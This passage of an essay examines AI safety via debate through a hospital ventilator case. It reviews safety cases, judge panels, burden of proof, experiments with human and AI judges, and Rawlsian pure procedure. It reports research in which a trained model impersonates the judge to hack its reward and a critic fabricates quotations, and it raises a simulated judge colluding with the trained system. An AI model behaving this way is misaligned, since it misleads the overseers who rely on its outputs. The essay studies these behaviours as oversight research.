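The requirement has two parts because the developer may use a model to simulate human judges. People's judgements must not differ systematically from the truth by more than a certain amount, and the model's judgements must not differ systematically from people's by more than a certain amount. Trial debates in subjects such as mathematics could provide evidence about people's systematic errors, but success in mathematics may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers. In those subjects,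 the developer could at least see whether the judgements look reasonable and avoid known biases, but would miss undiscovered ones. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable.

The simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent what people would decide, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the model is capable of such deception, but doubt that this would be enough for very capable models. They also suggest improving the human judgements, for example by giving judges better tools and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Blocking would be awkward in the ventilator debate, because the judge has to answer the question most likely to provoke bias, which is whether the first patient has a claim to the machine.

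A later experiment found systematic error in human judgements even on questions with a known answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. When one side used techniques such as technical jargon or fallacious reasoning, verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary arguments might have less effect.

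Buhl and colleagues' safety case excludes questions that involve value judgements, and they expect moral and emotional biases to be less common in AI research. A safety case for debates about ventilators could not exclude such questions. Judges could still be tested on mathematics problems, which have an answer key, but the results would reveal little about moral bias.

Claims 3 and 4 would also be harder to support in a hospital. For claim 3, the developer would keep training the system through debate while it was in use to stop its error rate from rising, which assumes that the judges keep giving good verdicts. For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues chose a setting in which serious harm would take many bad actions. The system works in an isolated data centre, and its research papers must pass several debates before anyone uses them. In the ventilator case, a single mistaken verdict could kill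 someone.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more generally, because they tend to justify a system after developers have built it. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to think about hazards throughout a system's life. For debate, that would mean deciding before training what error rate the hospital could accept, and measuring the actual rate again whenever the debaters, judges or kinds of question changed.

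### Adding more judges

A panel can correct some of its members' mistakes. If seven judges are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time. A verdict for an answer from this panel would raise the answer's probability from 20% to 63%, whereas one member's verdict would raise it only to 37%. But if a shared bias makes all seven judges wrong on the same 30% of questions, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

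Most real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses a formula for how much the share of mistaken votes varies from one question to the next:

variance = *ε*(1 − *ε*)/*K* × [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*].

Here *K* is the number of judges, *ε* is each judge's error rate, and *ρ* is the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always make the same mistakes. When *ρ* is 0.3, the share of mistaken votes among seven judges varies as much as it would among 2.5 independent judges, and adding more judges would never raise that equivalent number above 3.3. In the *SLMJury* experiments, the best jury of three models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, because the top models made most of the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues likewise found no reliable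 gain from increasing panels of AI judges from three to seven.

Majority voting among judges makes a shared moral bias worse. Suppose each of seven judges is right on 80% of factual questions but only 30% of questions about values, and their errors are otherwise independent. The majority would be right on 97% of the factual questions and 13% of the questions about values. Tests with an answer key would measure only the accuracy on factual questions.

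### Burden of proof and appeal

Courts often treat one kind of mistake as worse than another. A criminal court should convict only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas in most civil cases the claimant must show only that a claim is more likely true than not. A debate could use a burden of proof in the same way. If wrongly moving the ventilator is *k* times as bad as wrongly leaving it, the doctors should move it only if the probability that moving it is permissible is above *k*/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 4, the threshold is 80%. Starting from 50%, one verdict in favour from a judge who is right 75% of the time would raise the probability to only 75%, but a second, independent verdict in favour from an equally reliable judge would raise it to 90%.

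Some debate experiments already use a rule of this kind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge decides whether one debater's answer to a mathematics question is correct. That debater bears the burden of proof, so if they rely on an advanced result without proving it, the judge must count the answer as incorrect, even though it might be right.

Buhl and colleagues' rule that a research paper must pass several debates has a similar effect. Suppose a paper has to win three independent debates before judges who are right 75% of the time. A false paper would pass 1.6% of the time and a true one 42%. The hospital could adopt such a rule if it was much more worried about accepting a wrong argument than rejecting a correct one, but most correct arguments for moving a ventilator would fail.

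It would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. If the debater who wants to move the ventilator must meet it, the first patient keeps the ventilator whenever there is serious doubt. That treats withdrawing treatment as worse than withholding it, which is what the debaters disagree about. Someone who shares the British Medical Association's view that there is no ethical difference between the two would have no reason to put the burden on that debater.

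Irving and Askell suggest that an AI system can usually fall back on inaction when it is uncertain, leaving time to gather more information or let people deliberate further. They admit this does not always work, as when a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve left or right around an obstacle. The ventilator case is similar, because doing nothing leaves the new patient without the machine.

Courts can also correct a verdict after giving it. *Procedural Justice* (Solum, 2004), a study of civil courts, mentions new trials, appeals, and collateral attacks, which challenge a judgment in a separate proceeding. Solum argues that even an elaborate system of this kind would leave some wrong judgments in place, which he calls irreducible procedural error. Judgments eventually have to be final, because people need to know what the law requires of them.

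Operators could easily adapt the new trial to debate by repeating a debate with a different judge, though this would help only if the second judge was unlikely to make the same mistake. They could also have a reviewer read the transcript for procedural errors, such as an invented fact or a question that the judge misunderstood. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which the judge chose the lying debater after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

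An appeal against the judge's view of the values is harder. Appeal courts can compare a judgment with the law, but a second judge of the ventilator debate may simply have different values. The best kind of appeal depends on what the independent standard is. If the standard is a moral fact, it makes sense to appeal to judges with different backgrounds, who are less likely to share the first judge's biases. If it is the first judge's own reflective equilibrium, the appeal should go back to that judge, with more time and the strongest objections to the verdict. But this would give a manipulative debater another chance to influence the judge.

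Every additional safeguard takes time or money. Solum thinks a court system that was always right would still be monstrously unfair if it took up each disputant's entire life. In *Principle, Policy, Procedure*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks how much accuracy people accused of crimes are entitled to, if not the most accurate trials possible, however expensive. He notes that if courts chose their procedures only by weighing what society as a whole would gain and lose, the accused would have no right to any particular level of accuracy. A hospital would face the same question when it set an acceptable error rate, because the hospital and its other patients would get the savings from a cheaper procedure, while the two patients in the case would bear the risk of a wrong verdict.

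Solum argues that accuracy is not enough to make a procedure fair, and that everyone with an interest in a civil dispute should also have a right to adequate participation in resolving it. In an AI debate about the ventilator, neither patient would be a debater, but the hospital could ask both patients, or their families, for statements and require the debaters to answer them. This might reveal factual errors, and it would let the people who could be harmed by a wrong verdict have their say before the judge decides.

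## How often does debate reach the right answer when the answer is known?

Operators who treat debate as an imperfect procedure have to certify its error rate, and the most direct way to measure it is to run debates on questions with known answers. Researchers have done this with stories, disputed scientific claims, mathematics, computer code and logic puzzles. In the main experiments with human judges, the judges were right between 58% and 88% of the time. The highest figures come from tests in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

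### Debates about hidden stories

Several experiments with human judges used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that reading a debate of one or two turns did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates between people who could quote from a story the judge could not otherwise see. Judges were right after 84% of these debates and 74% of consultancies. Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

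In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Judges were also more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

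A judge who cannot see the story may need only one sentence from it, and a debater has a strong incentive to quote that sentence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used AI judges and included mathematics, coding and logic questions on which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those questions, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering without a debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude that some of debate's early success came from retrieving evidence rather than helping judges check an answer. A judge in the ventilator case would probably have the patients' records, so the results from questions without hidden text are more relevant to that case.

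### People who start with strong beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. The language model GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with relevant sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. They called the claim true or false before and after each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

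Carro and colleagues chose ten technologies that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). About half of their judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The judges then decided a narrower question, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or only supported exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides without a hidden source, and each person judged one debate.

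| Questions and judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Unfamiliar technologies, all judges | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The abstract of the COVID-19 paper reports that debate brought an improvement of 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures are debate's lead over consultancy at the end of the session. Debate itself improved both groups by about seven points. The lead was large among mainstream judges because consultancy made them worse. The 4.7-point lead among sceptics could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

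Much of debate's advantage came from protecting people against bad advice. Among mainstream judges who started with the right answer and heard a consultant argue for the wrong one, only 39.5% still had the right answer at the end. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of all consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Because the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time, debate's advantage would probably be smaller against a more honest adviser.

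The judges were not good at knowing when they were right. A common measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would score 0.21, so the judges' ratings did worse than a constant figure would have.

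The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of claims about climate change. Across the two subjects, debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points.

Carro and colleagues found a larger gain, 16 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). But the judges began below 50%, largely because the researchers had made sure that many of them held false beliefs, so there was a lot to correct. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages match 38 right answers from 92 judges at the start and 53 at the end, and with so few judges the true final accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%.

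For certification, the final accuracy matters more than the gain. A verdict from a judge who is right 57.6% of the time multiplies the odds of the winning answer by only 1.36. It would raise that answer's probability from 50% to 58%, or from 20% to 25%. A verdict from a judge who is right 70% of the time, as in the COVID-19 debates, would raise it from 50% to 70%, or from 20% to 37%.

Operators could get somewhat more accurate results by using only confident verdicts. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judges from two of their experiments, 61.3% were right after the debate. Among those who were at least 75% confident, 74.0% were right. Raising the cut-off to 85% increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts, so operators would have to settle most cases another way.

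Voting also helped human judges. The accuracy of small groups who voted after the debate rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and with votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges before a final answer did not improve accuracy further.

### Does a benefit on one question carry over to another?

Carro and colleagues also had some judges read a debate about one question and then answer a different question on the same topic, to test whether the debate helped. For example, a judge who had read about supersonic policy in the 1970s might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

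These judges were right 50.6% of the time on the question before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the related question after it. The interval around the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the rate expected from guessing, and the test against guessing gave p = 1.0. These results do not establish Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit of debate transfers across related subtopics.

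That p-value does not show that transfer failed, either. The researchers corrected it for the number of hypotheses they tested, which can raise an unremarkable p-value to 1. The final percentage matches 52 right answers out of 89, for which a simple uncorrected test would give a p-value of about 0.14.

Their other argument is that judges did almost equally well whether they answered the debated question or the related one, with a difference of only 0.8 points. But the interval around that difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result is compatible with both full transfer and no transfer. A small difference with a narrow interval would be much better evidence.

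Both questions in this test were factual and concerned the same technology. If researchers have not yet shown that debate's benefit carries over from one such question to another, they have no basis for assuming that it carries over from a factual question about supersonic aircraft to the question of whether a patient has a claim to a ventilator.

### AI judges and reward signals

People cannot judge every debate in a large training run, so developers would often have an AI judge decide which debater gets the reward. The title of Carro and colleagues' paper says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate, but the results varied by model. When the researchers planted no beliefs in the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When they gave half the judges false general beliefs, GPT-4o gained 7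 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little room to improve without planted beliefs.

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps an AI judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check. One model proposed a solution, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

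Elasky and colleagues found that debate made the judge better at sorting correct solutions from incorrect ones in three of five pairings of models. The gains were between 7 and 16 points on a measure that averages performance on the two kinds of solution. In these three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution, and the judge checked what the critic said. Debate made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge often summarised the criticism as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

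These results suggest that, before relying on debate, developers should check whether the judge checks the critic's claims and whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does. Developers could observe the first on any subject, but they need an answer key to measure the second.

Training makes the test harder because the debaters adapt to the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* examines whether debate prevents reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a language model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, and only the researchers saw the answer key.

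Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's decisions continued to match the answer key about as well as before, and the model held its peak accuracy for many more training steps. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on the answer key produced 77.3%.

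Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the criticisms. Without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer arguments. The researchers think that debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They had told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but because training rewarded winning, these critics became as adversarial as the others.

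When the researchers weakened the judge further by not letting it reason before answering, the critic began to invent quotations and falsely accuse the proposer of errors. Letting the proposer reply nearly restored the model's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found that replies added nothing, but their debaters had not trained against the judge. Replies may therefore help only once a critic has learned to make false claims.

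Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, question whether the two systems should be rivals. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two AI advisers disagreed and one was right. In their alternative to debate, the advisers look for exactly where they disagree, and either can switch to the other's answer. A weaker AI judge then gives the final answer.

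The judges were right on 62.1% of questions after this collaboration and 57.0% after reading two independent arguments, with no exchange between the advisers. After a debate between advisers who had to keep their positions, they were right on only 49.2%.

The judge added very little to the better result. The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge almost always accepted their answer. The better adviser in each pair was right on 64.6% of these questions alone, so a judge who knew which adviser was better and always followed it would have done slightly better. In the one pairing where Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different strength, collaboration helped the weakest, while stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

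Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers reason reliably and follow their instructions. Oversight methods exist partly because developers cannot take this for granted. If two advisers agreed that the first patient had no claim to the ventilator, and the judge accepted this as readily as the judges in the experiment did, the AI systems would in effect have made the moral decision.

### From known answers to the ventilator

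The ventilator question shares some features with these tests, but far more of those features apply to the survival estimates than to whether the first patient has a claim to keep the ventilator.

| Feature of the tests | The survival estimates | The first patient's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters have the answer | Partly, from records of similar patients | No |
| The debaters know more than the judge | Yes, if they have studied the records | They may know more arguments, but nobody can measure who is better at finding the answer |
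| One debater has to defend a false answer | Yes, if they disagree about an estimate | Only if there is an independent standard |
| The judge can check a source or a single step | Yes | Only facts and logic, not how much the claim should count |
| The judge may start with a strong opinion | Yes | Yes |

Debate could therefore help a hospital with the factual part of the question, and the hospital could measure how much it helps. It could have debaters argue about patients' chances in old cases where the outcome is known, then compare the verdicts with what happened. This would take many cases, because a patient with a 20% chance of survival sometimes lives.

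The moral part removes one difficulty for the dishonest debater. Someone who argues for a false statement about a story has to misquote it, leave something out or invent something, and the opponent can point this out. In the ventilator debate, one side can say that the first patient met the criteria for treatment and relied on receiving it. The other can say that the order of arrival was luck. Both statements may be true, so the judge has to decide how much each one counts, and exposing lies does not settle that.

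An honest opponent could still help by pointing out that the judge has accepted a principle in one case and rejected it in another, or that nobody has considered the patients who will arrive tomorrow. An AI system trained on a lot of medical ethics would probably be better at this than most judges. But finding a contradiction does not determine which of the two judgements to give up, and the experiments measured the judges' final answers rather than their consistency.

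In the mathematics experiment, the researchers compared the models' answers with the correct ones, so they could see that the model trained without a critic was getting worse. A hospital training debaters on values would have no answer key, so it would see the rewards rise without knowing whether the arguments were improving. The researchers warn that on subjective questions, AI judges may find it much harder to distinguish sound reasoning from plausible or flattering arguments.

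### Why contested facts are the nearest proxy

Disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate are closer to the ventilator case than mathematics problems are, because many people already have firm opinions about them and trust different sources, and some resist correction. Experiments with these claims can test whether debate changes confident people's minds and whether it works equally well for people on opposite sides. Among judges who started out wrong about a COVID-19 claim, 61.5% of those with low confidence corrected themselves after a debate, compared with 33.3% of those with high confidence. Confident judges could be similarly hard to persuade in debates about values.

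The COVID-19 experiment was a fairly mild test of bias, because a judge's general view of the pandemic had little effect on whether they judged a specific claim correctly. Before the debate, mainstream judges were correct on 64.2% of the claims and sceptics on 62.0%. Carro and colleagues tested bias more severely by choosing false general beliefs that would lead people to the wrong specific answer.

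Even a severe test of this kind needs an answer key to distinguish correction from harm. Mainstream judges changed their answer in 24.1% of the COVID-19 debates, moving from wrong to right in 15.5% of debates and from right to wrong in 8.6%. The benefit of debate here is the difference between those last two percentages. If a quarter of the judges in ventilator debates changed their minds, researchers would know that the debates had influenced them, but without an answer key they could not tell which changes were corrections.

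The people in the COVID-19 experiment also disagreed about something that further evidence could settle. A sceptic and a believer may trust different studies, but both are trying to work out what masks and vaccines do. In the ventilator case, by contrast, two judges could agree on each patient's chance of survival, what each patient had been told and what every other hospital does, and still disagree about whether the first patient may keep the ventilator. Practice in weighing studies does not obviously prepare anyone for that kind of disagreement.

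Experimenters could come closer to testing debate on values by using moral questions on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether a doctor may take a ventilator from a patient in return for a bribe. Most judges would be right before the debate, so the experiment could not show that debate improves moral judgement, but it could show how often a skilled debater talks people out of a sound view. A high rate would be a good reason not to use the same debaters and judges on harder questions, but a low rate would be weak evidence about cases in which both sides have a reasonable argument.

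If the independent standard is the judge's own reflective equilibrium, researchers could also compare the verdict with what the same judge thinks after several weeks with the full records, the best writing on both sides and conversations with the people affected. Frequent changes of mind would suggest that short debates do not reveal what people would think on reflection. Agreement between the verdict and the later view would be weaker evidence that they do, because someone who has publicly decided a case may look for reasons to stand by the decision. A control group could reflect on the question without seeing the debate first. If its members reached different conclusions from similar people who saw the debate before reflecting, the debate would have influenced the standard used to test it.

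## If debate is a pure procedure, can a fair debate make its own verdict right?

If debate about values is a pure procedure, no right answer exists before the debate, and a fair debate makes its verdict right. If an equally fair debate had gone the other way, the opposite verdict would have been right. A hospital that used such debates would therefore have no error rate to measure.

This would solve the problem of the missing answer key, because operators would have to certify only that the debate was fair. Rawls saw a similar advantage in using pure procedure to share out income. Once a society's institutions are just, nobody has to track and judge every change in each person's circumstances. But operators who rely on a pure procedure have to actually carry it out, and they need an explanation of how a debate's fairness could make an answer right.

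### Why the debate must actually take place

Suppose Ann and Ben have £100 each and bet it all on a coin toss. If Ann wins, she fairly ends up with £200 and Ben with nothing. If she steals Ben's £100 instead, they end up with the same amounts. Rawls points out that almost any distribution would be just if it were enough that a fair bet could have produced it, so a bet can make the result fair only if people actually made it.

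The same is true of debate. When a question divides reasonable people, either answer could win a fair debate, so the fact that one answer could have won is no reason to prefer it to the other.

The procedure must also bring about the result. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund imagines staking his watch on a coin toss against his uncle. Estlund loses, but his uncle never learns the result and takes the watch because he had already planned to. Although the toss was fair and the uncle won it, it does not make it fair for him to have the watch. Similarly, if a hospital has already decided to move the ventilator and holds a debate for show, a favourable verdict does not justify the decision.

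This requirement rules out a shortcut in the original proposal for debate. Irving and colleagues expected that a trained system could state its answer without holding a debate. A developer could also train a separate model to predict what judges would decide. If debate is an imperfect procedure, skipping it may be worthwhile. Suppose judges are right in 75% of debates and the model predicts their verdicts correctly 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent of theirs, its answers are right 72.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25). The hospital loses 2.5 percentage points of accuracy but doesn't have to hold the debate.

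If debate is a pure procedure, however, the model only predicts a verdict that nobody has given. Perfect accuracy would not help. If Ann and Ben never made the bet, she has no right to his £100, even if someone could have known for certain that she would win the toss.

Estlund discusses a political version of this shortcut, in which a government replaces elections with very accurate readings of what people want. He compares it to the case of someone who has asked a friend never to invite them to dinner merely because they would like to be invited. The friend correctly guesses that they would like it and invites them anyway, which gives them what they wanted but goes against what they said. Estlund also expects reasonable people to disagree about who can read their wishes reliably. A hospital that replaced its judge with a model of the judge would face the same disagreement about whether the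 model was reliable.

The hospital might hold one fair debate about whether to use the model in all later cases. Charles (2013), in *The Proceduralist Case for Judicial Review*, examines a similar case in politics, where a majority votes to hand some of its decisions to another body. He argues that the vote alone is not enough. The questions must also be ones that a procedure other than majority vote can settle, and the new procedure must be fair and appropriate for them. He thinks giving questions about constitutional rights to a court meets these conditions, but electing a dictator does not. By this reasoning, the prediction model would have to be a fair and appropriate way of deciding who gets a ventilator, whatever the debate concluded.

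### Arguments that nobody made

Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a debate about whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali. Bali wins after an exchange about the traveller's passport. The debaters could have argued about the weather instead. One would say that Bali is too hot, and the other that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The first would say that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Alaska would lose again when the second pointed out that it is January.

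Irving and Askell think a judge who hears only the exchange about the passport can treat it as evidence that any other exchange would also have favoured Bali. A skilled debater for Alaska would have chosen the argument most likely to win, so if that argument failed, the others would probably have failed too. They note that this depends on how well the debaters can predict which arguments will win.

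The inference makes sense if one vacation really would be better for the traveller. If debate is a pure procedure, the judge doesn't need it, because the exchange about the passport is enough to make Bali the right answer. If Alaska would have won an argument about the weather, that suggests an imperfect debate's verdict depended on which subject the debaters happened to choose, but in a pure debate it matters no more than how Ann's bet would have turned out with a different coin. Operators who treat debate as pure therefore lose one of the main reasons for trusting a short debate, that it indicates how all the other arguments would have gone.

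If debate is an imperfect procedure, repeating a debate gives the hospital more evidence about which verdict is right. But if debate is a pure procedure and the second verdict contradicts the first, both have an equal claim to be right. The hospital can avoid this only by deciding beforehand which debate will count, just as gamblers have to agree before the first toss whether they are playing best of three.

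### The original position, which never takes place

Rawls's most important use of pure procedure seems to break the rule that people must actually carry the procedure out. He designed the original position so that any principles people agree to in it are just, but he calls it purely hypothetical and says that nothing like it ever needs to happen. In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980), he went further and suggested that the fairness of the situation transfers to the principles people agree to in it, and that there are no moral facts apart from the procedure for constructing those principles. If an agreement that nobody made can show which principles are just, it is not obvious why a debate that nobody held could not show which verdict is right.

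A series of fair bets can end in many ways, but Rawls designed the original position to have only one outcome. The people in it are equally rational and do not know what distinguishes them from one another, so the same arguments convince all of them. Anyone who takes up this point of view, at any time, must reach the same conclusion. Rawls wanted the reasoning to be as strict as geometry, but admitted his own fell far short.

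Anyone can therefore carry out the procedure by reasoning within its restrictions. Rawls's theory is a form of constructivism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Constructivism* describes as the view that the best political principles are the outcome of an appropriate form of thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy*, the principles are sound because they "can be represented as the outcome" of the right procedure. People don't need to have actually met and agreed on them.

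This suggests a way to reconcile the two parts of Rawls's theory. People have to carry out the procedure to settle on an outcome if the fair conditions leave several open, but if the conditions allow only one, working out what it is is enough.

AI debate is more like gambling in this respect. Judges have different values and debaters choose different arguments, so two fair debates can reach opposite verdicts. If designers made the conditions so strict that every fair debate would end the same way, anyone who could reason under those conditions could work out the verdict without a debate, and a real debate could get it wrong. Rawls accepts that people trying to reason as if in the original position will probably be influenced by their own inclinations, so they can be mistaken about what it implies. With conditions that strict, the ideal verdict would be an independent standard, and a real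 debate would be an imperfect way of finding it.

Estlund makes a similar point about theories that judge political decisions by what people would decide in an ideal discussion. Whether a decision could have come from such a discussion does not depend on how anyone actually made it. The original position therefore gives little support to the idea that a real debate can be a pure procedure.

Rawls also points out that his argument depends on the list of principles he gives people to choose from, and that the list might omit a better one. A debate about whether to move the ventilator has the same limitation. Even if the verdict were right as a choice between the two answers, it would not show that either was better than sending the new patient to another hospital.

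### From fair holdings to right answers

Estlund introduces the central difficulty with a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*, which asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same about debate: does the judge choose an answer because it is right, or is it right because the judge chose it? If debate is a pure procedure, the judge's choice makes the answer right.

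If debate is a pure procedure, the judge is trying to work out whether the first patient has a claim to the ventilator when there is nothing to discover, and either verdict will be right as long as the debate is fair. But to take the arguments seriously, the judge has to assume, before reaching a verdict, that some are better than others.

Estlund raises a similar problem for the view that political discussion is valuable because it helps people recognise good reasons, even if it does not lead to better decisions. If discussion helps people recognise better reasons, something other than the discussion must make those reasons better. He allows that people might understand the reasons better without changing their votes, or that too few people might change their votes to affect the result. Neither possibility helps AI debate, because the judge's verdict is meant to depend on the arguments.

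Gamblers do not have this problem. Ann and Ben each own £100 and have agreed to give it up if they lose the coin toss, so the bet can make it fair for Ann to have the £200, even though the toss isn't meant to show who deserves it. The two patients have not staked their chances of survival or agreed to accept the result of a debate.

A procedure can make some statements true. An election can make someone the mayor, and a hospital committee can make it hospital policy that doctors may move a ventilator from one patient to another. If the hospital gave a debate the same power, the debate's verdict could set that policy too. It is much harder to see how a debate could make it true that the first patient has no claim strong enough to prevent the move.

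Suppose 100 hospitals hold equally fair debates about identical cases, and 60 decide that the doctors may move the ventilator while 40 decide that they may not. If there is one right answer for all of them, at least 40 verdicts are wrong, but if debate is a pure procedure, all 100 are right. This makes sense if each verdict is only about what the doctors in that hospital may do, just as 100 pairs of gamblers can end up with different but fair amounts of money. But opposite verdicts cannot both be right about whether, as a general moral principle, already having a ventilator gives a patient a claim to keep it, so a pure procedure could at most settle what each hospital may do.

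Rawls also distinguished pure procedure from what he called allocative justice, which applies when people divide a fixed set of goods among particular individuals whose needs and desires they know. The individuals did not produce the goods together and have no earlier claims on them. In such cases, he thought it natural to divide the goods according to need, or even to maximize total satisfaction.

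The ventilator case looks like a problem of this kind, with one machine and two patients whose needs are known. If neither patient has an earlier claim, a standard for allocating the machine exists before any debate starts. If the first patient does have an earlier claim, at least part of the answer still exists before the debate. Either way, Rawls's theory gives a hospital little reason to treat this debate as a pure procedure.

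### The coin-flip objection

Estlund's main objection to valuing democracy only for its fairness is that tossing a coin is fair too. A country could choose between two proposed laws this way and save the time and expense of campaigns and voting. Almost nobody would accept this, so something besides fairness must matter. He suggests that people expect a decision that takes voters' views into account to be at least somewhat better than a random one.

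He is writing about what justifies enforcing laws, rather than what makes moral answers true, but the objection also applies to debate. If a fair procedure were enough to make an answer right, the hospital could toss a coin to settle whether the first patient has a claim to the ventilator. A second toss might give the opposite answer, with just as much support. Anyone who thinks a debate can make an answer right when a coin toss cannot has to explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that a debate responds to reasons, but that again assumes some reasons are already better than others before the verdict.

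Estlund argues that a coin toss is fairer than a vote. He calls a procedure fully anonymous if its result would stay the same no matter which features of the people involved were changed. A coin toss meets this condition, but a vote does not, because its result depends on people's choices. The result of an AI debate depends on the judge's beliefs and the debaters' skill, so by this measure a debate would also be less fair than a coin toss.

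Fairness alone does not explain why a decision should depend on persuasiveness rather than skill at darts, so it is not enough to reply that fairness requires listening to both sides. Estlund answers that reply with a contest in which people throw darts at a board that lists the possible decisions, and the decision with the most darts wins. Everyone has an equal chance to use their skill, but good throwers are more likely to get what they want, just as persuasive speakers are in a discussion. The objection is especially awkward for AI debate, because developers train debaters to win.

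Estlund also considers a reply from the political philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks that giving many views a hearing shows respect for people as thinking beings. Estlund asks what this respect would add if discussion produced no better decisions than choosing at random. His question may not settle the matter, since people often want a hearing even when they know it won't change the result. But a hearing shows respect to the people whose views it includes, and an AI debate need not include the patients' views. Even if it did, showing them respect would not make the verdict correct.

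Estlund argues that people need a merely fair way to decide only when they cannot agree on the right decision or on how to find a good one. He describes a group deciding whether to hike to the other side of an island. If everyone already agreed on the right decision, they would act on it. If they didn't, they could ask an expert they all trusted or send scouts to look at the route.

The hospital can check the patients' chances of survival against records, so it need not rely on fairness alone for that part of the decision. People may disagree so deeply about the first patient's claim that they have no accepted way to judge it. A fair procedure would then let the doctors act despite the disagreement, but it would not show who is right. If fairness were all that mattered, a lottery between the patients would do just as well as a debate, and it would not reward the better debater.

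### Do the fair conditions already contain a moral standard?

William Nelson questioned the category of pure procedure itself in "The Very Idea of Pure Procedural Justice" (1980). Estlund places him among theorists who think political decisions are legitimate only if they are correct by an independent standard. Newey (2012) concludes that none of Rawls's three kinds of procedure gives a satisfactory account of procedural justice.

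People need moral judgement to decide which conditions are fair, which is one reason to doubt that any procedure is entirely pure. Rawls illustrates this with an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who used bargaining theory to divide playing time between two musicians, Matthew and Luke. Matthew, a trumpeter, prefers both of them playing at once to silence, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence. Matthew therefore has the stronger threat, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

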